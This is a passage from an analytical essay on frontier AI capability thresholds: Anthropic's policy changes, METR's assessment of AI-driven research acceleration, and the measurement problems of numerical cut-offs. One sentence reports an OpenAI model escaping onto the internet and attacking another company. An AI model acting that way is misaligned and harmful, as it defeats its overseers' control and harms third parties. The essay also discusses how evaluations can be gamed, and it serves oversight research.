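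Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, above the old 2–8 hour range. If Anthropic was right that the model could not do an entry-level researcher's job, a threshold set at 8 hours would have been crossed too early for that harm. A sceptic could reply that the company moved to a vaguer standard just as its models approached the old one. The dates fit both explanations. Benzinga (2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic's most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to "saturate", meaning they no longer measured all of its models' improvement.

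The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The 2026 policy separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

### Laws and official codes

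According to GovAI, companies' frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. None of these laws, nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, appears to set a figure for the length or complexity of tasks. Their best-known figures are for training compute. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. California leaves large developers to define their own capability thresholds, so for now the wording in the table above matters more than any legal figure for capability.

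### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most thorough outside check so far on whether a developer was near such a threshold. METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

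Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the rate had been 1.3 or 3 times the old one. They confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

The benchmark evidence alone would not support a firm conclusion. It came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Estimates ranged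 from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

METR therefore relied heavily on other evidence, including internal training metrics and what researchers said about their work. METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to protect information that could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

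Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the benchmark analysis is only the part of the case that METR could show. Unreleased models were important even to that part, because one could explain the data from public models alone as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

Anthropic said in documents for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

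The baseline is one reason for doubt. METR compared recent progress with a 19-month period, while Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. If the fastest such period was 20% faster than METR's baseline, the acceleration falls from 1.9-fold to 1.6-fold. The evidence shows that Anthropic was close to the threshold, but the public part of it doesn't establish whether Anthropic had crossed it.

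### Which uses need equal steps

A rule with a single cut-off needs only a scale that ranks tasks correctly by difficulty. If a regulator replaced the number of changed lines with its base-2 logarithm, the cut-off would move from 200 to 7.6 and the same tasks would lie above it. The 200-line rule fails because it ranks tasks incorrectly, which changing the spacing of the scale cannot fix. Checking whether a new model is more capable than the last one also needs only a correct ranking.

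A threshold of "double the rate of progress" requires a scale with equal intervals. Suppose a model scores 100, its successor scores 110 a year later, and the next model scores 130 a year after that. Progress has doubled from 10 points a year to 20. But if each point above 110 represents only half as much real improvement, the last score is worth 120 and progress has not accelerated, even though the models rank in the same order. This is how different assumptions about task difficulty could move METR's estimate from 1.1 to 2.9. A threshold defined by acceleration therefore requires a stricter scale than the old threshold in hours did.

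Safety margins have the same weakness, because they depend on models taking a predictable time to get from the alert to the cut-off. In the flat region of METR's older scale, between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, a threefold margin would give almost no warning.

Even on a scale with equal steps, the choice of what to measure can matter more than the number chosen as the threshold. In Cotra's simple model, algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of research labour multiplied by experiment compute, so doubling or tripling it with the same compute takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra estimates that overall AI progress would double if algorithmic progress roughly doubled or tripled, and that sustaining this would now take perhaps a tenfold speed-up in labour. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. On these figures,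 AI would have reached a threshold of doubled productivity much earlier than one of doubled progress.

Evaluators can avoid a complexity scale by giving everyone the same task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Hours are a ratio scale here, and evaluators don't have to rate the task's difficulty against other tasks. But the result covers one kind of work, and it compares two models with each other, not with working without AI. A threshold would need many such tasks, and it would again matter which ones evaluators chose.

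### A public number or a judgement

The best argument for a numerical cut-off is that, without one, it can be unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up that AI gave its research at less than twofold. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it considered probably too high, but also called it "plausible" that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's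 view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

An earlier report had similar problems. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the case was a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of the small sample and how the questions were framed.

After one of OpenAI's models escaped onto the internet and attacked another company, Fortune (2026) reported that experts disagreed about whether the model had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if it hadn't, OpenAI needed to explain "how this threshold works". For a later model, OpenAI combined test results with expert assessments and concluded that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". A threshold that relies on judgment can therefore lead a company to act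 against its commercial interest, but outsiders can't easily tell why one model meets it and another doesn't.

A developer that applies its own threshold also has a reason to find that its model has not crossed it. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category without outside evaluators in the safety documentation for GPT-5.5, and calls for concrete criteria fixed in advance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that framework, criticises its reliance on internal judgement. Anthropic must obtain external review of a heavily redacted risk report only if it concludes that a model has crossed the AI research threshold, although a trust that helps govern the company can also request a review.

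Outside evaluators reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities.

A public numerical threshold makes such pressure easier to see. If a rule names the tasks, the scaffold and the required score, anyone with access to the model can repeat the test, and a company that redefines success to stay below the threshold has to do so openly. But publishing the tasks lets developers train on them, so a regulator would have to keep some tasks secret and replace them regularly, and outsiders could then no longer repeat the full test. A numerical threshold can also give false reassurance. Under the 200-line rule, the developer of Agent B could truthfully report that its model had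 scored below the threshold.

A crude threshold is less objectionable when crossing it triggers only an outside review. An early cut-off that is sometimes triggered by mechanical edits would lead to some unnecessary reviews, but the reviewers could consider evidence that no benchmark captures. Anthropic's policy similarly suggests that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards. But an ordering as bad as that of patch size would still let some dangerous agents through without a review, however low the regulator set the cut-off.
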